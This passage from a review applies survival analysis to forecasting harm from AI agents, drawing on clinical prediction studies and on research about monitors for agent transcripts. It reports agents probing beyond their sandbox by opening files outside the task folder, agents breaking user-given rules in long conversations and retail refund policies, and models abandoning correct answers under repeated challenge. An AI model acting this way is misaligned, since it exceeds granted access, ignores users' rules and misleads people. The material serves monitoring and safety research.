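To score a new patient, the model compares them with 50 patients from the training set, called *anchors*. The risk score is the share of comparisons in which the model predicts that the new patient will have the event first. If it predicts this in 40 of the 50 comparisons, the score is 0.8. The score ranks patients by risk, so 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of death.

| Outcome | Patients | Events | Cox | Llama | Qwen | Logistic regression on pairs |
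|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 9,928 | 2,213 | 0.753 | 0.776 | 0.784 | 0.749 |
| Fragility fracture | 11,522 | 859 | 0.737 | 0.742 | 0.741 | 0.738 |

The last four columns give C-indices. The paper reports improvements over Cox of 3.1% for intensive-care deaths and 0.5% for fractures, which match the percentage-point gaps in the table between Cox and the better language model for each outcome. The fracture gain is very small compared with the 95% interval for each model, which is about 0.08 wide. The intervals also overlap for intensive-care deaths, but the gain there is larger and both language models show it. A neural version of Cox reached 0.770, so part of the improvement may come from a more flexible model.

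Because the logistic regression used the same pairs, it helps to separate the effect of the language model from that of the pairwise method. It did no better than Cox on intensive-care deaths, which suggests that the language model itself added something there. It did about as well as the language models on fractures.

Scoring transcripts with pairwise prompts would take a lot of compute. The backup run described earlier has 2,100 tokens. If the anchors were about as long, scoring the run would mean processing 50 pairs, or about 210,000 tokens.

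Counting yes/no answers also produces ties. If the comparisons are consistent, about 2% of transcripts will outrank all 50 randomly chosen anchors. About 200 out of 10,000 would then tie for the highest risk, and someone with time to review only 50 couldn't use the scores to choose among them. Averaging the model's probabilities instead would break most of these ties.

### Training a language model to write out risks

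In *From Hazard Functions to Language Space*, Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026) used a survival model's risk estimates to train a language model. In one experiment, they fitted a Cox model to half of a dataset of 500 heart-attack patients, 43% of whom died during follow-up. The Cox model gave each patient in that half a one-year risk of death. They then fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to read a patient's details and write the Cox risk as text, such as "0.2374". This avoids the problem of censored labels because every patient has a Cox risk, whether or not they died.

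On the other half of the patients, the Cox model had a C-index of 0.766 and the language model 0.756. The language model's calibration error was slightly higher, at 0.071 against 0.058. As Kuo and colleagues acknowledge, the Cox model limits what a language model trained to copy it can learn. The language model also received the same 11 facts about each patient as the Cox model, so it had no extra information that might have made up for its copying errors.

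SafePred-8B, the smaller agent-safety model discussed earlier, was similarly trained on the predictions of larger language models, but the teacher model here was at least trained on real outcomes. The method could help a developer who has a good survival model based on structured data and wants forecasts from transcripts where those data are missing, but nobody has shown that it works for this purpose.

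LLMSurvival and the Cox-taught model both used structured data rewritten as text. The intensive-care prompts, for example, consisted of severity scores for variables such as age, heart rate and urine output. These studies show that a language model can work as a survival model, but they don't test whether it can read notes or transcripts.

### From tables to notes

Early comparisons favoured trained models. *ClinicalBench* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2024) tested 22 open language models on hospital records. It converted the codes for each patient's diagnoses, procedures and drugs into words and asked the models to predict deaths in hospital, readmissions and length of stay. For deaths in one of the two databases, the best trained model had an AUROC of 0.96, while 15 prompted models of up to 9 billion parameters scored between 0.76 and 0.87. For readmissions, all 15 scored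 below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. The trained models still did better when trained on only 5% of the data. The best trained model also beat most fine-tuned language models. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues) likewise found that models trained on local health records did better.

Those language models are now several generations old, and their input was lists of codes. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also tested models on the text of discharge summaries. It compared BERT-style encoders fine-tuned on 8,750 patients with newer language models that had no training on the task.

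| Model | Death: AUROC | Death: AUPRC | Readmission: AUROC | Readmission: AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron, fine-tuned | 0.915 | 0.714 | 0.760 | 0.590 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.940 | 0.580 | 0.759 | 0.664 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 0.971 | 0.652 | 0.873 | 0.785 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 0.976 | 0.696 | 0.582 | 0.563 |
| o3-mini-high, prompted | 0.975 | 0.717 | 0.876 | 0.755 |

GatorTron, which was pretrained on clinical text and then fine-tuned, was the best of the five encoders. The best prompted models clearly beat it on AUROC for both deaths and readmissions. On AUPRC, which is more informative about rare events, they beat it only for readmissions. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest AUROC for deaths but did little better than chance on readmissions.

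The results for deaths are a poor guide to forecasting because the summary describes a stay that has already ended. A model may find the death, or the decision to stop treatment, in the text. Predicting readmission within 30 days is closer to real forecasting, although that outcome also counts deaths after discharge. The test set was small, with 200 patients, 17 deaths and 53 readmissions.

The encoders were also at a disadvantage because they could read only 512 tokens of each summary, compared with 8,192 for the prompted models. One encoder, Clinical-Longformer, can accept 4,096, but Zhu and colleagues used the shorter limit for all of them. The experiment therefore compares prompted models that read most or all of a document with trained models that read only the beginning. As the backup example showed, the beginning of a transcript can easily omit the harmful step.

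### Zero-shot prompts against ten training cases

Zhu and colleagues also compared prompted models with conventional models trained on only ten cases, five with the outcome and five without. This comparison is the most relevant to a developer who has recorded very few harms, but it used structured records, such as repeated laboratory measurements, instead of notes.

In MIMIC-IV, the database that also supplied the summaries, prompted language models had higher AUROCs than the best models trained on ten cases, but lower AUROCs than the best models trained on the full dataset of thousands. In predicting deaths, GPT-4o scored 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the best model trained on ten cases and 0.94 for the best trained on the full dataset. In predicting readmissions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.74, compared with 0.70 and 0.83 for the best trained models.

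The first of those results reverses when performance is measured by AUPRC. For deaths, the best model trained on ten cases scored 0.55 and the best prompted model scored 0.44. For readmissions, the corresponding scores were 0.49 and 0.44. In a second dataset, of COVID-19 patients in Wuhan, a model trained on ten cases predicted deaths with an AUROC of 0.99, while the best prompted model scored 0.97. Ten cases are evidently enough to train an accurate model when a few measurements nearly determine the outcome.

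Picking the best of many models on the same 200 test patients also inflates the top scores, and the uncertainty is large, with a standard deviation of 0.06 for the score of 0.80. The fair conclusion is that zero-shot prompting and training on ten cases are roughly comparable, and which one does better depends on the task and the measure.

### Showing the model similar patients

A developer with some past cases might add them to the prompt instead of training on them. An earlier study of breast cancer and glioma found that this could improve predictions when the cases were similar to the new patient. Zhan, Wang and colleagues tested why in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (November 2026).

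One study used 14,164 discharge summaries from patients with any of 11 types of cancer to predict death within 90 days of leaving hospital. The prompt for Qwen3-8B contained either the patient's summary alone or the summary preceded by five other patients' summaries and outcomes. Those five were either the most similar patients in the training data or a random selection.

| Prompt | AUROC | Accuracy | Share predicted to die |
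|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only, original wording | 0.828 | 46.9% | 69% |
| Summary only, revised wording | 0.858 | 75.1% | 36% |
| Five random patients added | 0.809 | 82.7% | 18% |
| Five similar patients added | 0.818 | 82.8% | 18% |

About 16% of the patients died, so a model that predicts survival for everyone would have an accuracy of 83.6%, higher than any prompt in the table. Adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy because the model had been predicting far too many deaths and now predicted fewer. The examples also made the ranking worse, and examples from similar patients were hardly any better than random ones.

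The examples appear to have distracted the model from the patient's own summary. Zhan and colleagues measured how much the model's answer depended on its answer without examples and on the number of deaths among the examples. With similar patients as examples, the weights were 0.55 and 0.43, whereas they would have been 1 and 0 if the examples had no effect. The share of similar patients who died predicted the new patient's death with an AUROC of 0.72, but the summary alone gave 0.86, so adding the examples made the model rely partly on a weaker predictor.

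A better method for finding similar patients recovered about half of the loss, and the larger Qwen3-32B lost less, but examples never improved the ranking. The models all came from one family. The prompts with examples were also about six times as long as those without, which may account for some of the loss. Still, someone who adds past incidents to a judge's prompt should also test the prompt with random cases in their place. Otherwise, a change in how often the judge predicts harm could look like better judgement.

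The wording of the prompt also mattered. When the prompt contained no examples, rewording it cut the share of patients predicted to die from 69% to 36%, so a probability from a prompted judge means little on its own.

### Trained classifiers on the same notes

Zhan and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on between 264 and 1,733 summaries for each cancer. The smallest training sets contained about 60 deaths. A logistic regression on frozen embeddings ranked patients about as well as the revised zero-shot prompt. Their AUROCs differed by 0.006, which could easily be chance. A regression on word frequencies was slightly worse, by 0.014.

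This near-tie contrasts with the large gap for readmissions in *ClinicRealm*. The outcomes and models differ, but text length may also explain part of the contrast. The typical summary in Zhan and colleagues' cohorts had between 2,500 and 3,500 tokens, depending on the cancer, and their prompts included up to 3,000 of those tokens. An encoder limited to 512 tokens would have processed at most a fifth of such a summary.

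With Qwen3-8B, combining the two approaches worked best. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the model's hidden states after it processed the zero-shot prompt, using 8,126 patients from all 11 cancers. This raised the AUROC from 0.858 to 0.868, a small gain whose 95% interval excludes zero. The larger Qwen3-32B reached 0.871 from the summary alone, without this training. Training on hidden states is close to putting a survival head on a language model's embeddings, although this classifier predicted a yes/no outcome at 90 days and did not need to handle much censoring.

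The prompted model's probabilities were poor. Its Brier score was 0.227 with the revised wording and 0.144 with similar patients. Giving every patient the average death rate for their cancer would have scored better, at about 0.13. The most accurate cut-offs were 0.998 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The model identified higher-risk patients fairly well, but a score of 0.95 did not mean anywhere near a 95% chance of death.

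### When the answer is already in the text

Gondara, Sayle and colleagues (2025), in *Small or Large?*, found a clearer advantage for trained models. They classified pathology reports from a cancer registry in British Columbia, comparing fine-tuned encoders with a zero-shot Mistral model of 12 billion parameters. The scores are F1, averaged over the categories:

| Task | Training reports | Mistral, zero-shot | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | GatorTron, fine-tuned |
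|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the tumour be reported? | 40,000 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Which of 19 tumour groups? | 16,000 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Which of six leukaemia types? | 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

With 1,000 reports, only the fine-tuned encoders that had been pretrained on enough relevant text beat Mistral, the large model. RoBERTa, a general-purpose encoder, and a small encoder designed for pathology both scored below Mistral, although the abstract says that the fine-tuned encoders consistently beat it.

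Further training on a million unlabelled reports from the same registry raised GatorTron's score on the leukaemia task from 0.78 to 0.89, but made no difference on the two tasks with more labelled data. The gain on the task with fewer labels is encouraging for agent developers, who usually have many transcripts but few known harms.

In these tasks, a pathologist has already described the tumour and the model has to apply the registry's categories, so no forecast is required. The closest equivalent for agents is checking whether a transcript breaks a written rule. Fine-tuning may teach a model a company's rules very well without helping it predict which violations will cause damage next month. Mistral is also older and much smaller than the models a developer could now use as a judge.

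### Conditions that favour each approach

Without any recorded harms, prompting is the only one of these options available. With about ten recorded harms, no option was consistently better in *ClinicRealm*. With 60 deaths or more, simple classifiers on embeddings roughly matched a small prompted model on notes. The forests that ranked patients better than GPT-5.6-Sol had data on about 900 deaths or more. These numbers are only a rough guide because the studies used different outcomes and models. Even the rarest outcome affected more than 6% of patients, so none of the studies shows how well either approach would work when harm follows one action in 1,000.

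Trained models have the clearest advantage on tables, where the meaning of a number depends on the local population. Prompted models are strongest on notes, where they can use general knowledge to interpret what a doctor wrote. Agent transcripts are text, which favours prompting, but they lack the expert judgement in doctors' notes. A doctor's summary may say, for example, that the patient is going to a hospice, and in most of Zhan and colleagues' cancer groups at least 85% of those patients died within 90 days.

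Language models have also learned from a large literature on cancer survival, but there is no comparable literature on agent harm. A judge may know that deleting backups is dangerous without knowing how often someone needs one of the deleted files within 30 days. GPT-5.6-Sol's fairly accurate survival predictions are therefore only weak evidence that a language model can accurately predict when an agent's action will cause harm.

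For ranking, such as choosing which transcripts to review, a prompted judge is a reasonable first choice. For absolute risk, it needs correcting with outcome data. The correction can be much simpler than a full survival model on embeddings. If s is the log-odds of the judge's score, a developer could use

hₖ = sigmoid(bₖ + w·s)

where hₖ is the hazard in month k, bₖ sets the baseline for that month, and w determines how strongly the judge's score affects the risk. With 12 monthly intervals, this model has 13 weights, compared with 1,036 for the restricted head on 1,024-number embeddings. A few dozen harms could be enough to estimate it, especially with wider intervals. If w is positive, the model keeps the judge's ranking and adds what the judge lacks, which is a probability and a time scale based on observed harm. The developer can add the embedding later, once there are enough harms to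 test whether it improves the forecast.

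## Time-to-event studies of AI agents and conversations

Researchers have also begun to apply survival methods to AI systems. These studies track mistakes, unsafe responses and unwanted actions that happen while the system is running, so none measures delayed harm. Several use no text, but one fine-tunes a text encoder to predict how long a language model will go without an unsafe response, which makes it the closest published work to a survival model on transcripts.

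That study is *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025). *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) measures how long models keep to a correct answer when a user keeps challenging it. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), agents had to wait for a larger reward instead of taking a smaller one immediately. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) followed agents through a series of tasks, much as epidemiologists follow groups of people.

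| Study | Event | Clock | Censoring | Text in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidov and colleagues | First response that a classifier labels toxic | Responses to one prompt | When the sampling budget runs out | Yes, a fine-tuned encoder for the prompt |
| Li and colleagues | First answer that abandons the correct one | Turns | After 8 turns | Only as distances between embeddings |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | First early claim of the reward | Steps | After 20 steps | No |
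| Jiang and Colditz | First action outside the assigned folder, or a wrong answer | Tasks, and commands within a task | None occurred | No |

### Predicting an unsafe response from the prompt

A prompt that usually gets a harmless response from a language model may get a toxic one once in a thousand attempts. Davidov and colleagues count the attempts up to the first unsafe response. If they stop before seeing one, the count is censored.

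Their prompts were the first halves of 99,442 sentences from a dataset built to test for toxicity. A small model, Llama 3.2 1B, completed each sentence many times, and an automatic classifier labelled each completion as toxic or not. The researchers then fine-tuned ModernBERT-base on half of the prompts, with 500 completions for each, to predict the share of completions that would be toxic.

If the attempts are independent, this share, p, is also a hazard, so the encoder and its output layer amount to a discrete-time survival model with the same hazard at every step. For p = 0.001, there is a 90% chance that the first 105 responses are all safe, so 106 is a 90% lower bound on the time of the first unsafe response.

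Errors in the estimate of p make that bound inaccurate. To correct it, Davidov and colleagues use *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that use held-out cases to adjust a model's outputs until they are right at a chosen rate. They set aside a fifth of the prompts to test stricter and looser versions of the bound. For each version, they estimate how often an unsafe response arrives before the bound, and they keep the loosest version for which this estimate is at most 10%.

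Checking a bound of 106 can take over 100 responses, so checking thousands of prompts would take a lot of computation. The researchers therefore check only some prompts, chosen at random with known probabilities, and weight each one by 1 divided by its probability. A prompt that had a one-in-four chance of selection counts four times. Prompts with high bounds take more responses to check, so the method selects them less often, while keeping the average weight as low as the budget allows.

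The resulting guarantee holds however poor the encoder is. With probability 1 − δ over the calibration data, the share of new prompts whose first unsafe response comes no earlier than the bound is at least

90% − √((2γ² + 5)/n × log(1/δ))

where n is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest weight. The experiment had about 19,900 calibration prompts and limited the weights to 2. For δ = 5%, the formula guarantees about 86%. With 1,000 prompts it would guarantee only about 70%, so a developer with few cases would get little from it. In practice, the method came close to 90% at every budget tested. Without calibration, the bounds were too cautious on these prompts, and in a simulation they were not cautious enough.

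The guarantee is an average over all prompts, so it would still hold if the bounds were wrong for all of the riskiest 10% of prompts and right for the rest. Davidov and colleagues warn that someone who selects prompts with especially low or high bounds can't assume 90% coverage for that group, but a safety reviewer would want to select prompts this way. The guarantee also requires new prompts to resemble the old ones, and it applies to the classifier's toxicity labels, which may differ from people's judgments.

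Most of the conditions that made this experiment possible are missing when studying delayed harm from agents. The researchers generated about 30 million responses, and the classifier could immediately label whether each one looked harmful. Nobody can repeat a real deployment 500 times and count how many runs caused damage. The researchers also decided how long to sample each prompt before seeing any responses, which made the censoring independent of the outcome. A developer waiting for harm can't choose how much time has passed since each run. The weighting could still be useful to a developer who audits old transcripts at random with known probabilities.

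### Embeddings reduced to distances

Li and colleagues asked nine language models 700 questions on academic subjects. When a model answered correctly, they challenged its answer in up to eight follow-up messages. The event was the first time the model abandoned its correct answer. The data contain 36,951 turns.

A sentence encoder turned each user message into an embedding, eₜ. The study's main measure of *drift* is the cosine distance between consecutive messages:

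drift at turn t = 1 − cos(eₜ₋₁, eₜ)

The distance is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. A second measure compares the new message with an embedding of the whole conversation before it. The third, *cumulative drift*, is the running total of the first measure, so values of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2 give 0.9.

The survival models received these three distances along with the message's length, the subject, the difficulty and the name of the language model, but not the embeddings themselves. A distance measures how much a message differs from the previous one, but not how it differs, so a polite change of subject and an insult could have the same drift. The follow-up messages also came from eight templates, so drift partly reflects which template came next, and some templates may be more persuasive than others.

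| Survival model | C-index | Integrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.861 | 0.344 |
| Cox with interactions | 0.868 | 0.343 |
| Weibull accelerated failure time | 0.874 | 0.180 |
| Weibull accelerated failure time with interactions | 0.869 | 0.175 |
| Random survival forest | 0.845 | 0.190 |

The interactions let the effect of drift vary by language model. Accelerated-failure-time models did best on both measures, although the differences in ranking are small. A log-logistic version matched the Weibull model's C-index of 0.874.

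Li and colleagues attribute the Cox models' poor Brier scores to non-proportional hazards. They tested whether each feature's effect on the hazard stayed the same from turn to turn. The effect changed for drift between consecutive messages (p = 0.032, or 0.021 with interactions) and, more clearly, for the interactions themselves (p = 0.003). They found no significant change for cumulative drift or message length.

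This explanation is probably incomplete. The Cox models had worse Brier scores than the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast. Non-proportional hazards distort the differences between conversations, but a Cox model normally still matches the average survival curve fairly well. The accelerated-failure-time scores also look odd, because by turn 8 they had fallen to 0.027 for the Weibull model and 0.000 for the log-normal model. Scores that low would require near-perfect prediction of which conversations would last, which is hard to reconcile with a C-index of about 0.87. The ranking results are therefore more trustworthy than the apparent advantage in calibration.

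The most surprising result is that sudden drift raised the risk of failure while cumulative drift seemed to lower it. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt when a conversation moves gradually. A simpler possibility is that longer conversations have more time to accumulate drift. The accelerated-failure-time models use one summary of drift per conversation, and if that summary covers every turn before the failure, a high total partly reflects how long the conversation survived. The Cox models avoid this problem by comparing conversations at the same turn, and they also showed a protective effect. Yet the paper elsewhere describes the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 turns. The protective effect is therefore too uncertain for a developer to rely on.

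The study also used its model as a monitor that calculates, after each turn, the chance of failure within the next two turns as 1 − S(t + 2)/S(t). If survival is 0.80 at turn 3 and 0.60 at turn 5, that chance is 25%. In a test on 140 conversations, the monitor gave a warning before the failure in 76% of the 88 that failed, with a median lead of two turns. It gave a false alarm in 19% of the other 52. An alert based on drift alone caught 62% of the failures and gave false alarms in 32% of the other conversations.

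These figures mean that about 87% of the conversations with an alert went on to fail, but failures were very common in this test. If only one conversation in 1,000 failed and the monitor's rates stayed the same, about one alert in 250 would be correct.

### Models that use conditions or behaviour instead of text

Bogdanov and colleagues gave agents a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and receive two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim one marshmallow and end the run, or wait. The researchers varied the persona in the prompt, whether agents could see each other's choices, and whether they had to question themselves before acting. Agents claimed the reward early in about 17% of the 84,540 runs, which covered eight models.

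The hazard model is a logistic regression with the same form as the restricted discrete-time head described earlier, but it uses the experimental conditions as inputs instead of the embedding. A child persona multiplied the odds of claiming at each step by 8.65 compared with an adult persona. Compulsory self-questioning multiplied the odds by 1.10, and hiding the other agents' choices had almost no effect (odds ratio 0.99).

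The regression assumes that a condition changes the odds by the same factor at every step. The survival curves suggest that this assumption is poor for comparing models. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard, DeepSeek 3.1 tended to fail early, and Llama 3.1 8B's hazard peaked both early and late. No single multiplier can turn one of these shapes into another, so a developer who pools transcripts from several agents should consider giving each agent its own baseline hazards if there are enough events.

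The researchers classified only the reasoning that agents wrote just before claiming the reward. Impulse was the main theme in 42.6% of early claims but only 16.0% of late ones. Without the same analysis of agents that kept waiting, these figures can't show whether impulsive language predicts a claim. A survival model on text would need the reasoning of every agent still at risk of claiming when each claim occurred.

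Survival curves can be useful even without predictors. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses them to compare a vision-language model before and after safety training. The event is the first unsafe turn in a ten-turn dialogue. Each point on the Kaplan–Meier curve is the product, over all turns so far, of the share of remaining dialogues that stayed safe. The curve shows when a model tends to fail, but it gives every dialogue with that model the same forecast.

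Jiang and Colditz collected data in the way most like what a developer would have to do with real agents. They enrolled 200 agents built on nine models, gave each the same 18 data-analysis tasks, and recorded every command from the start. The event was *probing*, such as opening files outside the task folder, inspecting the machine, or trying something the environment blocked. The exposure was *curiosity*, which meant opening an unneeded file inside the task folder.

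Fixed rules scored curiosity and probing from the logs, and the analysis used logistic regression without embeddings. If an agent had been curious earlier in a task, its odds of probing were 1.96 times those of an agent that had never been curious (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55), after adjustment for the model, the task and the number of commands so far. Agents probed in 641 of the 3,600 tasks, but only 72 agents accounted for these, an average of about nine tasks each, so the data contain less information than 641 independent events would. Some agents may have a general tendency to explore, which would make curiosity a useful warning sign even if it doesn't cause probing.

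A second group of 106 agents worked through 20 tasks, and the outcome was a wrong or missing answer. Agents that had checked their data more often in earlier tasks had lower odds of a wrong answer in the next task (odds ratio 0.82 per standard deviation of checking).

The timing rules matter more for delayed harm than these results do. An agent counts as curious only from the moment it opens an unnecessary file. If the analysts had labelled it curious for the whole task, curiosity would look safer than it is. Agents that probed with their first command had no chance to be curious first, so the curious group would contain more agents that had lasted a while without probing. Epidemiologists call this *immortal-time bias*, and a summary of drift over a whole conversation can cause the same problem.

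The researchers also did not count finishing a task without probing as censoring, because it is a competing event. No agent left the study early, but a developer tracking harm over months will lose some cases and will need to record when and why each was lost.

### A pooled hazard can fall while no run becomes safer

Whether an agent's hazard falls over time makes a large difference to long deployments. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that break a safety rule the user gave many turns earlier, even when no one is attacking them. GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of cases when the rule appeared only far back in a long conversation, compared with 1.0% when the current request repeated it. The paper defines the hazard of a violation and derives its implications, but does not fit a survival model to the violations.

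If the hazard is always at least ε, the chance of a violation within n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a constant hazard of 1% per opportunity, the chance is 63% after 100 opportunities and approaches 100% as the number of opportunities grows. If the hazard starts at 1% and halves each time, the chance of a violation ever happening is only about 2%. Data in which the hazard falls could falsely reassure a developer, because the fall may come entirely from mixing different kinds of tasks.

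Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 easy tasks, with a 1% chance of failing at each step, and 1,000 hard ones, with a 20% chance. These chances never change. The expected numbers are:

| Step | Easy tasks still running | Hard tasks still running | Failures at this step | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 210 | 10.5% |
| 5 | 961 | 410 | 92 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 914 | 134 | 36 | 3.4% |
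| 20 | 826 | 14 | 11 | 1.3% |

The pooled hazard falls by almost 90% because most of the hard tasks have failed by step 20, leaving mainly easy ones. This forecast is correct if the developer knows only that a run has reached step 20, but it is too low for a run whose task is known to be hard, where the hazard is still 20%. It also becomes wrong overall if users start sending harder tasks. An embedding that separates easy from hard tasks would let the survival head learn the two constant hazards, though any differences in difficulty that the embedding misses would still make the predicted hazard decline.

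*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this argument to METR's measurements of task failure. METR plots an agent's chance of completing a task against the time a human would need for it. Zhao proves that such plots can't show that an agent's hazard falls as it works through a task, which other researchers had concluded after fitting survival curves to them. One of the curves in the paper is equally consistent with a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task, provided that tasks differ in difficulty in the right way.

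Running the same task twice provides some of the missing information. In the example above, 41% of 20-step runs succeed. If all the tasks were equally hard, two runs of the same task would both succeed 17% of the time (0.41²). They actually both succeed 33% of the time, because the successes are concentrated in the easy tasks. Single runs of 40-step tasks also succeed 33% of the time. Zhao shows that a constant hazard produces this match. If the hazard rose in proportion to time, the rate at which both runs succeed would instead match the success rate of single runs on tasks of about 28 steps.

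When Zhao applied this method to METR's data, none of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling hazard, and for several leading models the results pointed to a rising one. This reading depends on the assumption that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short task.

Zhao tested the assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which a 24-step task was identical to the first half of a 48-step task. In a pilot, the open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 87% of the short runs and 72% of the long ones. Longer tasks also made the shared steps harder in three further experiments, one on a different model. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect.

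*Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an analysis of 9,374 coding runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção, in which the usual association between longer runs and failure reversed after they controlled for task difficulty. A survival model for agents should therefore receive the original task with every prefix, even if most of the transcript must be cut. Without the task, the model can only predict the average hazard of two runs that look the same at step 20, though their hazards may be very different.

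## Benchmark experiments on predicting agent failure from partial transcripts

As soon as a run ends, a benchmark checks whether the agent completed its task, so researchers can collect tens of thousands of labelled runs without waiting for harm to appear. Several groups have used such runs to train monitors that predict from an unfinished transcript whether the agent will fail. These monitors usually predict failure better than prompted language models do, but much of their apparent skill may come from recognising hard tasks. Early in a run, they are barely better than chance at telling which of two attempts at the same task will fail. All of this evidence is about task failure, which often harms nobody.

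### How PrefixGuard works

PrefixGuard, developed by Huang and colleagues, predicts something close to what a survival model predicts. In the September 2026 version, a fixed parser turns each step of a run into a record of the tool, its arguments, the result and the status. The monitor then converts this record into a vector of 4,096 numbers using *TF-IDF*, which counts words and word pairs and gives less weight to common ones. TF-IDF treats "delete" and "remove" as unrelated, whereas a text encoder would usually give them similar embeddings.

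A small neural network then assigns each step a probability for each of 16 or 32 event types. The network learns these types during training so that they help predict failure. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) updates a short summary of the run after every step, and a sigmoid layer converts the summary into a risk between 0 and 1. The monitor doesn't call a language model while the agent is working.

The training label depends on a horizon of H steps. A prefix gets the label 1 if the run ends in failure and at most H steps remain, and 0 otherwise. For example, if a run fails at step 20 and H is 3, the prefixes ending at steps 17 to 20 get the label 1 and the first 16 get 0. If H is infinite, every prefix of a failed run gets 1.

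### How the label relates to a hazard

Success is a competing event here, so the three-step label corresponds to the cumulative incidence of failure over the next three steps. If each step has a 5% chance of ending in failure and a 10% chance of ending in success, the cumulative incidence is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05 + 0.85² × 0.05, or about 12.9%. Treating success as censoring would overestimate it at about 14.3%. PrefixGuard's labels avoid this error by counting successful runs as "no failure". The labels differ slightly from the cumulative incidence because they also include the final step of a failed run, when there is nothing left to forecast.

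A yes/no label works here because every run in the data has finished. A survival head would still make the forecasts consistent across horizons. Huang and colleagues trained a separate model for each horizon, so the five-step model can predict a lower risk than the three-step model for the same run. A discrete-time head that predicts both hazards would cover every horizon with one model, and its predicted risk could never fall as the horizon lengthened.

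### PrefixGuard against a prompted judge

Huang and colleagues tested PrefixGuard on runs from four benchmarks. WebArena tests agents on websites, τ²-Bench on customer service, SkillsBench on a mixture of tasks, and TerminalBench on command-line work. The scores below are AUPRCs for a three-step horizon, and the chance level is the share of prefixes labelled 1.

| Benchmark | Share labelled 1 | PrefixGuard | LSTM on tool names and statuses | LogBERT | DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge |
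|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 0.298 | 0.836 | 0.483 | 0.293 | 0.450 |
| τ²-Bench | 0.087 | 0.699 | 0.618 | 0.071 | 0.396 |
| SkillsBench | 0.087 | 0.591 | 0.468 | 0.076 | 0.080 |
| TerminalBench | 0.070 | 0.556 | 0.489 | 0.081 | 0.107 |

The judge received the task, the horizon and every step so far, and returned a whole number from 0 to 100. Its prompt defined the label in detail, including the rule that a failure more than three steps away counts as negative, but included no examples of past runs and no information about how often agents fail or how many steps they may take.

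The judge scored only 200 prefixes from each benchmark, while PrefixGuard's results cover the full test sets. At the event rates above, 200 prefixes from TerminalBench would include about 14 positives, so the judge's measured performance is imprecise. But this imprecision can't plausibly explain a gap as large as 0.591 to 0.080.

A more serious problem is that the three-step label rewards a monitor for predicting when a run will end. Suppose a predictor were given the end time of every run but no information about whether the run would succeed. If it flagged every prefix with at most three steps left, its AUPRC would roughly equal the share of runs that fail, which is 0.73 on SkillsBench and 0.67 on TerminalBench. Both figures are higher than PrefixGuard's scores. Unlike the judge, PrefixGuard could learn from thousands of runs how these agents tend to finish. The judge's poor scores therefore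 don't show that it can't recognise a run that is going wrong.

τ²-Bench is a better test of that ability because only about a third of its runs fail. The imaginary predictor would score 0.34 there, and both PrefixGuard and the judge did better. PrefixGuard's large lead on this benchmark is more convincing evidence that training on outcomes helped.

None of these experiments used embeddings from a modern text encoder. LogBERT is a small transformer that receives tool names and statuses instead of the text of each step. It learned only from successful runs, by filling in hidden events, and its score measures how unusual a run looks. Its near-random results are therefore weak evidence about how well a transformer trained on outcomes would predict failure.

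The LSTM, another recurrent network, did learn from the failure labels. PrefixGuard's advantage over it suggests that the content of the steps matters, although the LSTM trained for only three passes through the data and PrefixGuard for 24. The event types did not cause the improvement, since a GRU that received the TF-IDF vectors directly scored between 0.4 and 2.4 points higher on average. Text embeddings could replace the TF-IDF vectors, but Huang and colleagues did not try this.

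PrefixGuard turned its scores into warnings using a threshold intended to give false alarms on at most 10% of successful runs. With a three-step horizon, it warned of 99.7% of failures on τ²-Bench before the run ended, with false alarms on 12.3% of successful runs. On WebArena, it warned of 51.4% of failures, with false alarms on 7.4% of successful runs. The warnings came late. Counting missed failures as zero, the average warning came with 16.5% of the run left on τ²-Bench, or about two and a half steps in a run of average length, and 3.5% on WebArena, or about a third of a step.

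A monitor trained to predict task failure can also learn to treat rule-breaking as harmless. Huang and colleagues checked 359 retail runs from τ²-Bench against five written rules, such as sending refunds only to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. Agents broke at least one rule in 19 of the 94 failed runs, but also in 21 of the 265 successful ones. If the training labels are based on task failure, every step of those 21 runs is labeled safe.

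### A language model trained to audit each step

*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more even comparison, because its trained auditor and the prompted judges are all language models that receive the same text. The study covers groups of agents working together on mathematics, coding and general assistant tasks. After every step, the auditor must either let the run continue or raise an alarm and name the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction could have led to success.

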